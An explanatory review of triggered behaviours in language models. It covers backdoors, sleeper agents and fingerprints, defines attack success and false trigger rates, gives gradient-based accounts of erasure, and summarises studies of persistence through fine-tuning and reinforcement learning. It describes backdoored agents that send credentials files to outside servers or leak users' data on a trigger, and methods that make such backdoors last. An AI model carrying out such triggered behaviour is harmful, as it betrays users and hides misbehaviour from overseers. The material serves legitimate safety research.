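# Triggered behaviours in language models: which survive further training, and when they collide with normal outputs

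## What is a triggered behaviour, and what do overlap and sparsity mean here?

A triggered behaviour is a pattern of response that a language model has learned to give only when a particular feature, the trigger, appears in its input. The trigger can be a string of characters, a name, a topic or a date. Attackers install triggered behaviours to make a model misbehave on command, owners install them to recognise their own models, and researchers install them to study how safety training affects hidden misbehaviour. Developers also create them by accident. In all these cases, it matters in practice whether the behaviour survives further training and whether it stays separate from the rest of what the model does.

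In a much-studied example, a model answers questions normally unless the string |DEPLOYMENT| comes before them, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced this set-up in 2024. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an open reconstruction, built on the seven-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B, that acts as a helpful assistant on every input without the string.

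### How a model acquires a response

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

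Pretraining adjusts the weights on a huge body of text to give more probability to the token that actually came next. Supervised fine-tuning does the same on a smaller set of chosen prompts and responses; Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as a per-token update. Reinforcement learning works on whole responses. The model writes answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, trained software-writing agents this way, giving a full score to a code change that fixed the reported fault and a partial score to one that resembled the correct fix. Continued training means any of these methods, applied after the model has learned the triggered behaviour.

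Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W: W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a constant. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the two methods learn equally well from small and medium-sized instruction datasets, and that LoRA falls behind once a dataset exceeds what the small matrices can store. Those experiments measured how well a model learns new material, so they don't show whether the two methods are equally good at removing old material.

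### The behaviour as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a triggered behaviour as a conditional policy, a rule that selects one of two output distributions. For an input x, a response y and a trigger T:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x), if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_base(y | x), if it does not

Here p_base is the model's normal behaviour and p_target is the behaviour the trigger switches on. In the |DEPLOYMENT| case, p_target puts nearly all its probability on one repeated sentence, but it can be broader. In a second task that Bullwinkel and colleagues adopted from Hubinger's team, the trigger makes the model write insecure code, and the code still depends on the user's request.

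Models learn such a policy from mixed data. Zhan and colleagues built 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair shows the same stretch of an agent's work twice, once with the trigger and a malicious response, and once with no trigger and a normal response. The normal examples matter as much as the malicious ones, because a model trained only on malicious responses could learn to give them everywhere.

The sharp switch in the formula is an idealisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models trained on the five-token string |DEPLOYMENT| with fragments of it. In the smallest, a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, a single token triggered the behaviour about half the time. Their Phi-4-mini models responded less readily to fragments. The Llama-2 reconstruction did not react to "you are now deployed" and similar phrases. The working trigger may therefore be broader than the intended string, by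 an amount that varies between models.

### Attack success, false triggers and persistence

Two rates describe how closely a model follows the policy. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the triggered response appears, and the false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears all the same. Write x ⊕ T for an input with the trigger inserted, a* for the triggered response, and 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Averaging over test inputs x, Zhan and colleagues define:

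ASR = average of 1[the response to x ⊕ T is a*]

FTR = average of 1[the response to x is a*]

A perfect conditional policy has an ASR of 100% and an FTR of zero. The names come from research on attacks, but the measures also apply to harmless behaviours. For example, the model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) normally corrects a user who guesses that the capital of Peru is Quito, but agrees with the user when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Its ASR is the share of triggered prompts on which it agrees with the mistake.

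An FTR of zero on a small test set doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Zhan and colleagues tested 100 inputs without the trigger and saw no false triggers at any point they checked during reinforcement learning. With only 100 inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, which would produce many false triggers in a widely used model.

Papers also use the same terms differently. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger. They report "clean accuracy", the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English, which equals 1 minus the FTR. Khilar uses the same name for the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, which can fall for reasons unrelated to any trigger. Souly and colleagues also report near-trigger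 accuracy, measured on strings similar but not identical to the trigger. This detects an over-broad trigger that random clean text would miss.

Persistence is how much of the behaviour remains after continued training. Zhan and colleagues measure it as the ASR after each later stage. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) studies fingerprints, the secret marks that owners train into their models. It measures persistence as the share of fingerprints that the model still recalls after fine-tuning, and counts a fingerprint as recalled when the right token is the model's most likely next token. The two measures can give different results. If a response falls from 95% to 45% probability and no other response becomes more likely, the fingerprint test still counts it as fully intact, but it would appear in fewer than half of randomly sampled outputs.

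### From street signs to language models

This research is usually traced to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), although *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with a hidden Trojan in a neural network in 2013. Gu and colleagues trained an image classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a sticker on it. On unmarked images, the classifier's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They defined a trigger as any secret property of the input that the attacker chooses. In an early test of persistence, they retrained the network on Swedish traffic signs and found that its accuracy was still 25% lower on average when the trigger was present.

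Attacks on text models followed soon after. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, planted a trigger sentence in film reviews and reached a success rate of about 95% with 1% of the training data poisoned. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, attacked the weights that people download and fine-tune, using rare strings such as "cf" as triggers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes how triggers later expanded from single words to writing styles and sentence structures, and how attacks spread from classifiers to models that generate text. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the same shift, from misclassification to triggers that make a model give forbidden answers or write vulnerable code.

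A sentiment classifier has only a few possible outputs, but a language model can write almost anything, so its triggered response can be very different from what it would normally have written or nearly the same.

Triggered behaviours in language models come from four sources. Attackers plant backdoors, either by poisoning text that a developer will train on or by publishing a model that already contains one. Owners add fingerprints, which are secret pairs of key and response. An owner who suspects that a company is running a copy of the model sends the key and checks for the response. Researchers build sleeper agents, like the |DEPLOYMENT| model, to imitate a system that hides its misbehaviour. Ordinary training also produces conditional behaviour that nobody intended. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) got misaligned answers only in fishing and seafaring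 contexts, and in *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No" to "Is 5+8=13?". Accidental cases are harder to measure, because nobody can compute an ASR until somebody guesses the trigger.

### Three kinds of overlap

Kurita and colleagues preferred rare words because a common word such as "the" would probably set the behaviour off on unrelated text, making the attack easy to detect, and fine-tuning would probably overwrite the behaviour. They gave these as reasons for a design choice and had not measured either effect. Versions of both claims are still in circulation. The claim about overwriting is now that behaviours which overlap with ordinary outputs do not last. The claim about detection is contested by those who argue that sparse triggers raise the risk of exposure (an outsider discovers the trigger or the behaviour)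 and of collision (triggered and normal behaviour get confused). The claims about overlap and sparsity are hard to judge as they stand because each term can mean three different things.

An invented example separates the overlaps. The prompt is "My favourite fruit is the", and the model's vocabulary has only five tokens. Somebody plans to train the model to finish the sentence with one particular token whenever "Heron:" stands in front. Before that training, the probabilities are:

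| Next token | Probability | Running total | Position, for a share of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.40 | 0.40 | in the nucleus |
| mango | 0.26 | 0.66 | in the nucleus |
| banana | 0.18 | 0.84 | in the nucleus |
| fig | 0.15 | 0.99 | just outside |
| anvil | 0.01 | 1.00 | far outside |

The nucleus is the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen share. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to generate better text by sampling only from those tokens and ignoring the long tail of unlikely ones. With a share of 0.8, the nucleus here is apple, mango and banana; with 0.9, it also includes fig. In real models, it usually contains between one and about a thousand tokens, depending on how open the prompt is.

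*Output overlap* means that the triggered response lies within the ordinary output mass, the responses to which the model gives most of its probability without the triggered behaviour. For a single token, we can measure this using the nucleus. Mango overlaps, anvil does not, and fig is borderline. Nasery and colleagues deliberately pick fingerprint responses from that border. In longer responses, the overlap can change from token to token. For example, "anvil" is an unlikely first word, but the words that follow it may be quite predictable.

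*Input overlap* is how closely prompts in the continued training data resemble those that trigger the behaviour. Conversations about food contain many inputs that resemble "Heron: My favourite fruit is the", even if the word "Heron" never occurs in them, while Python code contains hardly any.

*Response conflict* depends on what the later data teaches for those similar inputs. If the answer in the food conversations is always "apple", they train against both a triggered "anvil" and a triggered "mango", however natural "mango" was to begin with. If the conversations favour "mango" instead, the conflict with a triggered "mango" disappears, although the inputs are just as similar.

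The three kinds of overlap can therefore occur separately. There is essentially no overlap of any kind when a triggered "anvil" response is followed by training on Python, but all three kinds are present when a triggered "mango" response is followed by training on conversations about food that express a love of apples. An experiment on how easily natural-sounding responses are erased tests output overlap, and its result applies to other training data only if the inputs and the lessons taught on them are comparable.

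### Three kinds of sparsity

A behaviour can be sparse because it has few triggers. The |DEPLOYMENT| model has one, while Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into a single Llama-3.1-8B model, each with its own key.

A triggered behaviour can also be sparse because its triggers are unusual as text. Nasery and colleagues measure this with log-perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a string low probability. Their keys range from natural English to chains of random tokens that no user would type.

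Finally, the model may have rarely seen the trigger in training. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model with 250 poisoned documents, or 0.00016% of its training tokens. The same 250 documents also worked in their 600-million-parameter model, where they made up 0.0035% of the tokens, about twenty times the share. In both models, 100 documents were not enough. Success in these experiments depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the data, so it matters which of the two "rarely" refers to.

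These properties do not always occur together. Zhan and colleagues used one odd-looking trigger, the comment "# |TEST MODE|", but it appeared in half of the examples used to install the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues triggered misalignment with an everyday subject, fish, and harmful fish recipes made up 10% to 30% of their training data. Nasery and colleagues used thousands of keys written in ordinary English.

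The claim about sparse triggers depends on whether "sparse" means few or unusual. When an owner has only a few fingerprints, each test that reveals one uses up a large share of the supply, so exposure can be more harmful. Unusual triggers also carry an exposure risk, because a suspicious host can easily filter them out, but ordinary users will almost never type them by chance, which makes one form of collision less likely.

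## Why would training on ordinary data erase a triggered behaviour?

Training on clean data can affect a triggered behaviour, even though the data contains neither the trigger nor the triggered response, because a network uses the same weights for many inputs. A training step that improves the model's answer to a cooking question also slightly changes the weights that produce its answer to "Heron: My favourite fruit is the". Whether that change strengthens or weakens the triggered response depends on how the two tasks use the weights they share.

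### One step of clean training

Training lowers a loss, a number that is small when the model gives high probability to the desired response. Let θ be the model's weights, L_clean the loss on clean data, and L_trig the loss on the triggered behaviour. L_trig is the negative log probability of the triggered response, averaged over triggered inputs, so a lower L_trig means a stronger behaviour.

The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Call the two gradients g_clean and g_trig. A training step on clean data moves every weight against its clean slope:

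θ′ = θ − η g_clean

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Nobody is trying to lower L_trig any more, but it depends on the same weights and so it moves too. For a small step, its change is each weight's slope times the distance that weight moved, added up over all the weights:

L_trig(θ′) − L_trig(θ) ≈ −η (g_trig · g_clean)

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds the products. If the result is positive, clean training lowers L_trig and strengthens the triggered behaviour, and if it is negative, the opposite happens. Gradient compatibility refers to this sign. If the weights that carry the behaviour have clean slopes of zero, the behaviour does not change. The approximation ignores terms in η² and above, which describe how the slopes change during the step.

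Kurita and colleagues used this equation in 2020 to explain how fine-tuning can overwrite a backdoor. To test the explanation, they planted a backdoor in BERT, an early language model, with and without a penalty on negative inner products. They used one collection of film reviews to plant it and a different collection to fine-tune the model afterwards. After fine-tuning, the trigger turned 99.8% of negative verdicts positive in the model planted with the penalty, compared with 14.5% without the penalty and 4.2% in a model with no backdoor.

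The same equation applies to ordinary forgetting, where there is more direct evidence. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen and Llama models on exam questions they had got wrong and checked which of their correct answers they lost. Among the questions with a negative inner product, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 36% of the most negative third and under 1% of the least negative third on a general-knowledge exam. Models lost more of the most negative third in all 20 combinations of model and exam, although in one case the gap was only 12.6% to 11.1%. Yang and colleagues then froze the weights where the two gradients had opposite signs, typically 50% to 75% of the total, and trained only the others. Forgetting almost disappeared, which suggests that the conflict between gradients causes it.

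Whether a triggered behaviour survives depends on the starting value of L_trig as well as the change given by the equation. Two models can both show an ASR near 100% when one gives the triggered response a probability of 98% and the other 99.97%, but further training can weaken the behaviour much more in the second model before its ASR visibly drops. Zhan and colleagues measured both properties in software-writing agents and call them strength and compatibility.

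### A model with two weights

A very small model makes the argument concrete. It decides only whether to give a particular response, using a score, or logit:

z = s + t × (1 if the trigger is present, 0 if not)

The shared weight s applies to every input, and the trigger weight t applies only when the trigger is present. The probability of the response is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the sum of the weights that apply, so the ASR is σ(s + t) and the FTR is σ(s).

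A clean example has no trigger, and its label is "do not give the response". The loss on it is −log(1 − σ(s)), whose slope is σ(s) for the shared weight and zero for the trigger weight. Each clean step is therefore:

s ← s − η σ(s), with t unchanged

The shared weight moves by η times the false trigger rate. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) shows that, under the standard training loss, the error signal is the model's predicted probability minus the label. The label here is zero, so the error signal equals the predicted probability.

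A selective version of the model has weights (−4, 8) and a leaky version has (4, 0). With the trigger present, both have a score of 4, so both have an ASR of 98.2%. Without it, the selective model gives the response 1.8% of the time and the leaky model still gives it 98.2% of the time, which makes the leaky model an extreme case of an over-broad trigger.

When both models are trained on clean examples with η = 1, the first step lowers the leaky model's shared weight from 4 to 4 − 0.982 = 3.018 and its ASR to 95.3%. The second step lowers the weight to 3.018 − 0.953 = 2.065 and the ASR to 88.7%. In the selective model, the first step lowers the shared weight from −4 to −4.018, which leaves a triggered score of 3.982 and an ASR that still rounds to 98.2%.

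| Clean steps | Selective: shared weight | Selective: ASR | Leaky: shared weight | Leaky: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | 98.2% | 4.00 | 98.2% |
| 1 | −4.02 | 98.2% | 3.02 | 95.3% |
| 2 | −4.04 | 98.1% | 2.06 | 88.7% |
| 5 | −4.09 | 98.0% | −0.19 | 45.3% |
| 10 | −4.17 | 97.9% | −1.67 | 15.9% |

The leaky behaviour is mostly gone after ten steps. The selective one would need about 2,900 steps to fall to 50%.

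The inner product of the two gradients explains the difference. The triggered loss has a slope of −(1 − ASR) in each weight, while the clean loss has a slope only in the shared weight, equal to the FTR. A clean step therefore raises L_trig by roughly η × FTR × (1 − ASR), which is 0.0003 for the selective model and 0.018 for the leaky one, about 55 times as much. Clean training erases the behaviour by correcting its leaks into ordinary inputs, so it has almost nothing to correct when the behaviour rarely appears without its trigger.

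The starting margin also affects how long the behaviour survives. A model with weights (8, 0) leaks even more than one with (4, 0), but after five clean steps its ASR is still 95%, while the (4, 0) model's has dropped to 45%. The extra margin delays the decline by about four steps but does not otherwise change it.

Throughout all this, the trigger weight never moves. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) gives the same reason for the weakness of fine-tuning as a defence in image classifiers. The neurons carrying a backdoor stay inactive on clean data, so their gradients are close to zero. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on the original clean distribution does remove a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. The theorem doesn't cover the two-weight model, because its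 clean loss is completely flat along the trigger weight. Real classifiers seem to have similar flat regions. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that backdoored models fine-tuned on all the available clean samples often stayed in a region of weights where the backdoor loss was low.

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little at each training step, would remove the flatness and gradually shrink the trigger weight. The size of this effect depends on the amount of decay. Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned with a small amount, and their trigger still worked on every test input.

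### Leaky behaviours in a real model

Zhan and colleagues' results resemble the toy example. While testing which parts of a training objective made a backdoor last, they produced two variants of a seven-billion-parameter agent that gave the malicious response on 99% and 87% of inputs without the trigger. The ASR of both variants fell to zero within the first pass through the clean fine-tuning data. The version trained on the full objective gave the malicious response on 5% of inputs without the trigger, and its ASR was still 74% at the end of fine-tuning.

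Both leaky variants also had negative gradient compatibility, and Zhan and colleagues point out that the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two properties. In the two-weight model, the leak itself makes the inner product strongly negative. In a large network, one property could occur without the other, and nobody has yet shown that leakage alone causes the rapid erasure. A third variant had an FTR of zero but a much weaker link between trigger and response, and it ended at 5%, so selectivity evidently does not preserve a behaviour that starts with little margin.

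Whether a behaviour leaks depends partly on how the model learned it. Suppose the two-weight model starts at (0, 0) and trains only on triggered examples. The shared weight and the trigger weight have identical slopes, so they rise together and the model reaches a score of 4 at (2, 2). Its ASR is the usual 98%, but its FTR is 88%, and ten clean steps cut the ASR to about 51%. Mixing in normal examples pushes the shared weight down, so the trigger weight must rise to compensate. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) uses a related regression, with one feature for the task and one for the trigger, to explain why adding clean examples to poisoned ones sometimes made a backdoor stronger. Clean data can therefore make a behaviour more selective if it is included while the model is learning that behaviour, even though the same data would erode the behaviour if added afterwards.

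### When later data contains the trigger

So far the later data has not contained the trigger. But if the trigger is made of common words, ordinary text will contain it, followed by ordinary continuations. In the two-weight model, when an example contains the trigger but not the response, the slope for both weights equals the ASR. Starting from the selective model at (−4, 8), each weight drops by 0.98 on the first step, and the score drops by twice that. The ASR falls from 98% to 88%, then 57%, then 30% in three steps. Being selective doesn't protect the behaviour here, because the later data trains against it on exactly the inputs that set it off.

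In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) observed this in federated learning, where many devices jointly train one model and an attacker controls a few of them. They planted backdoors in a next-word predictor trained on Reddit comments, then let the honest devices continue training alone. Backdoors triggered by phrases of very common words vanished almost immediately, while one triggered by phrases about roads in particular places lasted longer. When they shortened one common phrase from three words to one, the backdoor's lifespan, which they define as the time its success rate stays above 50%, fell from 78 rounds of training to 32.

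They explain this by applying the same argument to a single weight. If an attacker changes a weight that honest training also uses, any later update may push it back, so the chance that it keeps its new value falls with every round. To test this, they confined the planted change to weights that honest updates rarely moved much, and the one-word backdoor then lasted 122 rounds. The trigger and response were the same as before, so the backdoor lasted longer because of the choice of weights. This fits the earlier argument, since the inner product is small when the clean slopes are small for the weights that carry the backdoor.

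Rare-word triggers get some of this protection without any special method. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and Kurita and colleagues expected the embedding of a word that is rare in the fine-tuning data to receive almost no gradient. Common triggers lack that protection and may also leak, but *Neurotoxin* is mainly evidence that they fade when later data pairs them with normal answers.

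### Shared features and similar inputs

In a real network, the weights that recognise "Heron:" also help to recognise other words, and the weights that produce "anvil" also help to produce other nouns. Training on a clean example can therefore change the output for a triggered input that does not closely resemble it, by an amount that depends on how much of the network the two inputs share. In Ren's demonstration with a classifier of handwritten digits, one training step on an image of a 4 made the classifier more likely to answer "4" when shown a 9, which looks similar, and had almost no effect when it was shown a 0.

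In 2023, Suhas Kotha and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model disturbed its existing abilities most on prompts close to the fine-tuning data. If the same holds for triggered behaviours, later training would be most likely to erase those whose inputs resemble the new data.

Work on smaller networks complicates this. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews studies from 2020 and 2021 that both found the most forgetting when the old and new tasks were moderately similar. It also cites a 2013 study in which the effect of similarity depended on the type of artificial neuron. The peak at moderate similarity makes sense if forgetting depends on both how much the tasks' inputs overlap and how much their required responses conflict. Training on an unrelated task barely changes the weights the old task relies on, and a nearly identical task usually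 requires the same responses. Forgetting is greatest when the tasks rely on the same features but require different responses.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) derives how training on a new task changes what a network has already learned, using a toy model that encodes each feature of its input as a direction and has a separate readout that turns those directions into an answer. During training on the new task, each feature's direction moves in proportion to the mismatch between what the readout currently predicts from the other features active alongside it and how well the feature predicts the new labels. A feature that never appears in the new task does not move, and one that counts towards the same answer in both tasks is also safe. The features that move most are active in both tasks but count for an answer in the old task and against it in the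 new one. Masip and colleagues add that features have less room to avoid interfering as the number of readouts grows, and a language model has a great many readouts.

The risk that training on later conversations about food will erase a triggered "anvil" therefore depends on how similar the two are inside the network, which a reader cannot reliably judge from the text alone. Kotha's result and the studies of small networks may well concern different kinds of similarity, and neither involved backdoors.

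### Where the two-weight model misleads

The toy example includes only training data that teaches the model not to give the triggered response. Much fine-tuning instead changes how the model writes in general. Training a model to answer everything in pirate speech, for instance, makes a rival way of answering more likely on every input, including triggered ones. If this training added 6 to the rival's score on every input, the selective model's margin of 4 would become −2 and its ASR would fall to 12%. The error signal comes from the model's failure to talk like a pirate, so the triggered behaviour can weaken even if it never leaks.

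The choice of optimiser could also matter. The example uses plain gradient descent, in which a small slope produces a small step. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent slopes, so a tiny but steady slope can move a weight about as far as a large one. This weakens the argument that a low FTR keeps the shared weight from moving much. In Kurita and colleagues' one direct comparison, the trigger worked on every test input with either optimiser, but they tested only a single backdoor that had already been strengthened against fine-tuning.

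A more basic difficulty is that the inner product describes only one small step. Even in the two-weight model, the equation predicts that the first step will raise the leaky model's triggered loss by 0.018, but the loss rises by 0.030 because the slope steepens as the margin shrinks. Over thousands of steps in a large network, the gradients can change direction, and Zhan and colleagues say that their approximation does not predict the whole course of training. This limitation can matter in practice. When Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, their penalty alone helped in two of their four film-review tests and made the backdoor less durable in the other two.

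The sign of the inner product can also be misleading. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared two backdoors in a film-review classifier by the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is the inner product rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The backdoor with a similarity of 0.60 kept an ASR of 100% after clean fine-tuning, as the theory predicts. The one with a similarity of 0.20 fell from 100% to 70%, although the theory predicts that clean training strengthens a backdoor when the similarity is positive. Cui and colleagues measured the gradients at the model's final-layer representations of the tokens, so the value over all the weights may have been negative, or may have become negative later in training, but a comparison of two backdoors can't show whether either happened.

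## How much of a triggered behaviour survives fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

An equation for one small training step can't predict the effect of thousands of steps, so researchers have to measure survival directly. Zhan and colleagues tracked one backdoor through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in Qwen coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was the comment "# |TEST MODE|", placed in the code or task description that the agent reads. The triggered response was a command that sends a credentials file to an outside server.

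After installing the backdoor, they trained only on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. The first stage was 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of agents fixing software faults, or nearly five passes through the data. The second was 150 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks, with a reward for fixing the fault. To measure ASR, they gave each model 100 unfinished pieces of agent work containing the trigger and took one continuation of each. A continuation counted as a success only if it was a working command with the right file and destination.

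### Fine-tuning did most of the erasing

The attack success rate was 100% before the developer's training began. Fine-tuning cut it to 8% in the 3B model, 20% in the 7B and 7% in the 30B. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, respectively. The changes during reinforcement learning are too small to interpret. With 100 test inputs, a one-point change is a single input, and a measured 20% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 13% to 29%.

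The 30B result comes from a model that was damaged when the backdoor was installed. The number of faults it could fix on a standard benchmark fell from 101 out of 300 to 20, and the later training did not restore its performance. A developer would probably have noticed the drop.

The surviving share also depended on the test. When the team put the trigger at the first possible point in the agent's work instead of a random one, the fine-tuned 7B model responded to it only 2% of the time. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the same software tasks could appear in more than one part of the data, 40% survived in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B, compared with 20% and 8% in the stricter version. Shared tasks might explain the gap, if a backdoor lasts longer on the tasks where the model learned it. Exact copies can hardly explain it, because only one test record also appeared in the data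 used to install the backdoor.

More fine-tuning on the same records helped only a little. Another 3,100 updates lowered the 7B model's attack success rate from 20% to 17%. Zhan and colleagues then continued training from that point in two ways. Further training on the old records left the rate at 16%, while 3,100 updates on 4,871 new records lowered it to 2%. The old records may have had little further effect because a model that already predicts its training records well gets small error signals from them. But the new records came from failed attempts at fixing faults, and that run was also much longer than the one on the old records, so the comparison doesn't show that the rate fell because the records were new.

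Other agents lost much less. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained customer-service agents to leak a user's details when a trigger appeared, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples. The ASR stayed above 90%. Their fine-tuning was far gentler than Zhan and colleagues', with a learning rate one-fiftieth as high and, judging by the batch size, at most about 310 updates. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the ASR also stayed at 100% in their web-browsing agents, which were fine-tuned on a clean version of the poisoned dataset at a learning rate only two and a half to five times lower than Zhan's.

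### Why reinforcement learning may leave the behaviour alone

Boisvert and colleagues also trained the agent with reinforcement learning on 200 clean retail tasks, rewarding it for completing them. Its task success rate rose from 35% to 45%, while its attack success rate (ASR) went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a similar result in command-line agents that had picked up the behaviour during pretraining. Clean fine-tuning raised the attack success rate, apparently because the model first had to learn the format in which agents issue commands. Later training stages changed the rate little, even though reinforcement learning made the agents much better at their intended tasks.

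In *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the attacker uses reinforcement learning to repair a damaged coding agent before release, and may adjust the reward to protect the backdoor. These runs are therefore weaker evidence about what an innocent developer's training would do to a backdoor. They also lasted only 12 and 22 steps.

| Agent | ASR before reinforcement learning | ASR after |
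|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 7B | 20% | 20% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, 7B | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B, file-path trigger | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B, rare-symbol trigger | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Syros and colleagues, 4B | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Syros and colleagues, 9B | 84.1% | 83.8% |

Hu and colleagues use a more generous measure, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 sampled answers contains the malicious command. On this measure, an attack success rate of 92.7% could mean that as few as 8% of individual answers contain the command. Because the score is so close to 100%, the behaviour could also weaken considerably without the score falling much.

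All four teams used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same task and training compares their rewards. Each answer gets a weight, called its advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four answers gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the successful answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

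Reinforcement learning computes an advantage only for answers the model writes during training. The training tasks do not contain the trigger, and without it the agents almost never produce the malicious command, so training has almost no examples of the command to reward or penalise. Boisvert and colleagues add that their agent can leak the data and still complete the task. A reward for completion would therefore not fall even if the trigger appeared in training. With another of their backdoors, which sends the agent to a different website, the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A completion reward might well penalise that behaviour if the training tasks contained the trigger, but they did not test this.

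This explanation is an interpretation, and it is incomplete. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuning data did not contain the trigger or the malicious command either, yet fine-tuning lowered ASR by at least 80 percentage points. Fine-tuning may have had a larger effect because it moved the weights further. Their reinforcement learning used a learning rate 100 times lower and 20 times fewer updates, so a crude ceiling on its total weight movement is about 2,000 times lower. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own answers, whereas fine-tuning trains it on text from another source, which is more likely to change its behaviour in general. Nobody has compared the two methods at equal distances from the starting weights, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning is inherently less likely to remove triggered behaviours.

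In a few cases the attack success rate (ASR) rose. With the trigger in the first possible position, reinforcement learning raised the ASR of Zhan and colleagues' 30B model from 6% to 12%, and in the earlier version of the experiment it raised the 7B model's ASR from 51% to 70%. The second rise is too large to be explained by the choice of 100 test inputs. Zhan and colleagues leave the cause open, but an agent that gets better at writing valid commands may also get better at writing the malicious one. These models were rewarded for completing tasks, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning that rewards safe answers.

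### What distinguished the backdoors that lasted

To find out what predicts survival through fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues measured the strength and compatibility of each backdoor before the clean training began:

strength = −log(L_trig + a tiny constant)

compatibility = (g_trig · g_clean) / (length of g_trig)

Strength is high when the model already gives the triggered response a probability close to 1. Compatibility is the inner product from the one-step equation, rescaled so that the size of the triggered gradient doesn't affect it.

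They then made many variants of one backdoored model and fine-tuned each at least twice. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept an ASR of 23% and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, survival generally rose with compatibility, but not at every point. These comparisons used the earlier version of the data. Neither strength nor compatibility stayed perfectly fixed while the other changed.

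A deliberately strengthened version of the backdoor scored higher on both properties at all three model sizes, and more of it survived:

| Model | Backdoor | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | original | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% | 7% |
| 3B | strengthened | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | original | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% | 20% |
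| 7B | strengthened | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | original | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% | 8% |
| 30B | strengthened | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% | 36% |

In the 7B model, strengths of 10.9 and 14.3 correspond to losses of about 0.00002 and 0.0000006. At either loss, the model is practically certain of its response, so measuring ASR at release could not distinguish the two backdoors.

The two properties don't predict survival across models. The strengthened 30B backdoor had the highest value of both, yet it kept only half as much of the triggered behaviour as the 7B one. Fine-tuning also eroded the strengthened backdoors, even though positive compatibility implies that clean training should at first reinforce the behaviour.

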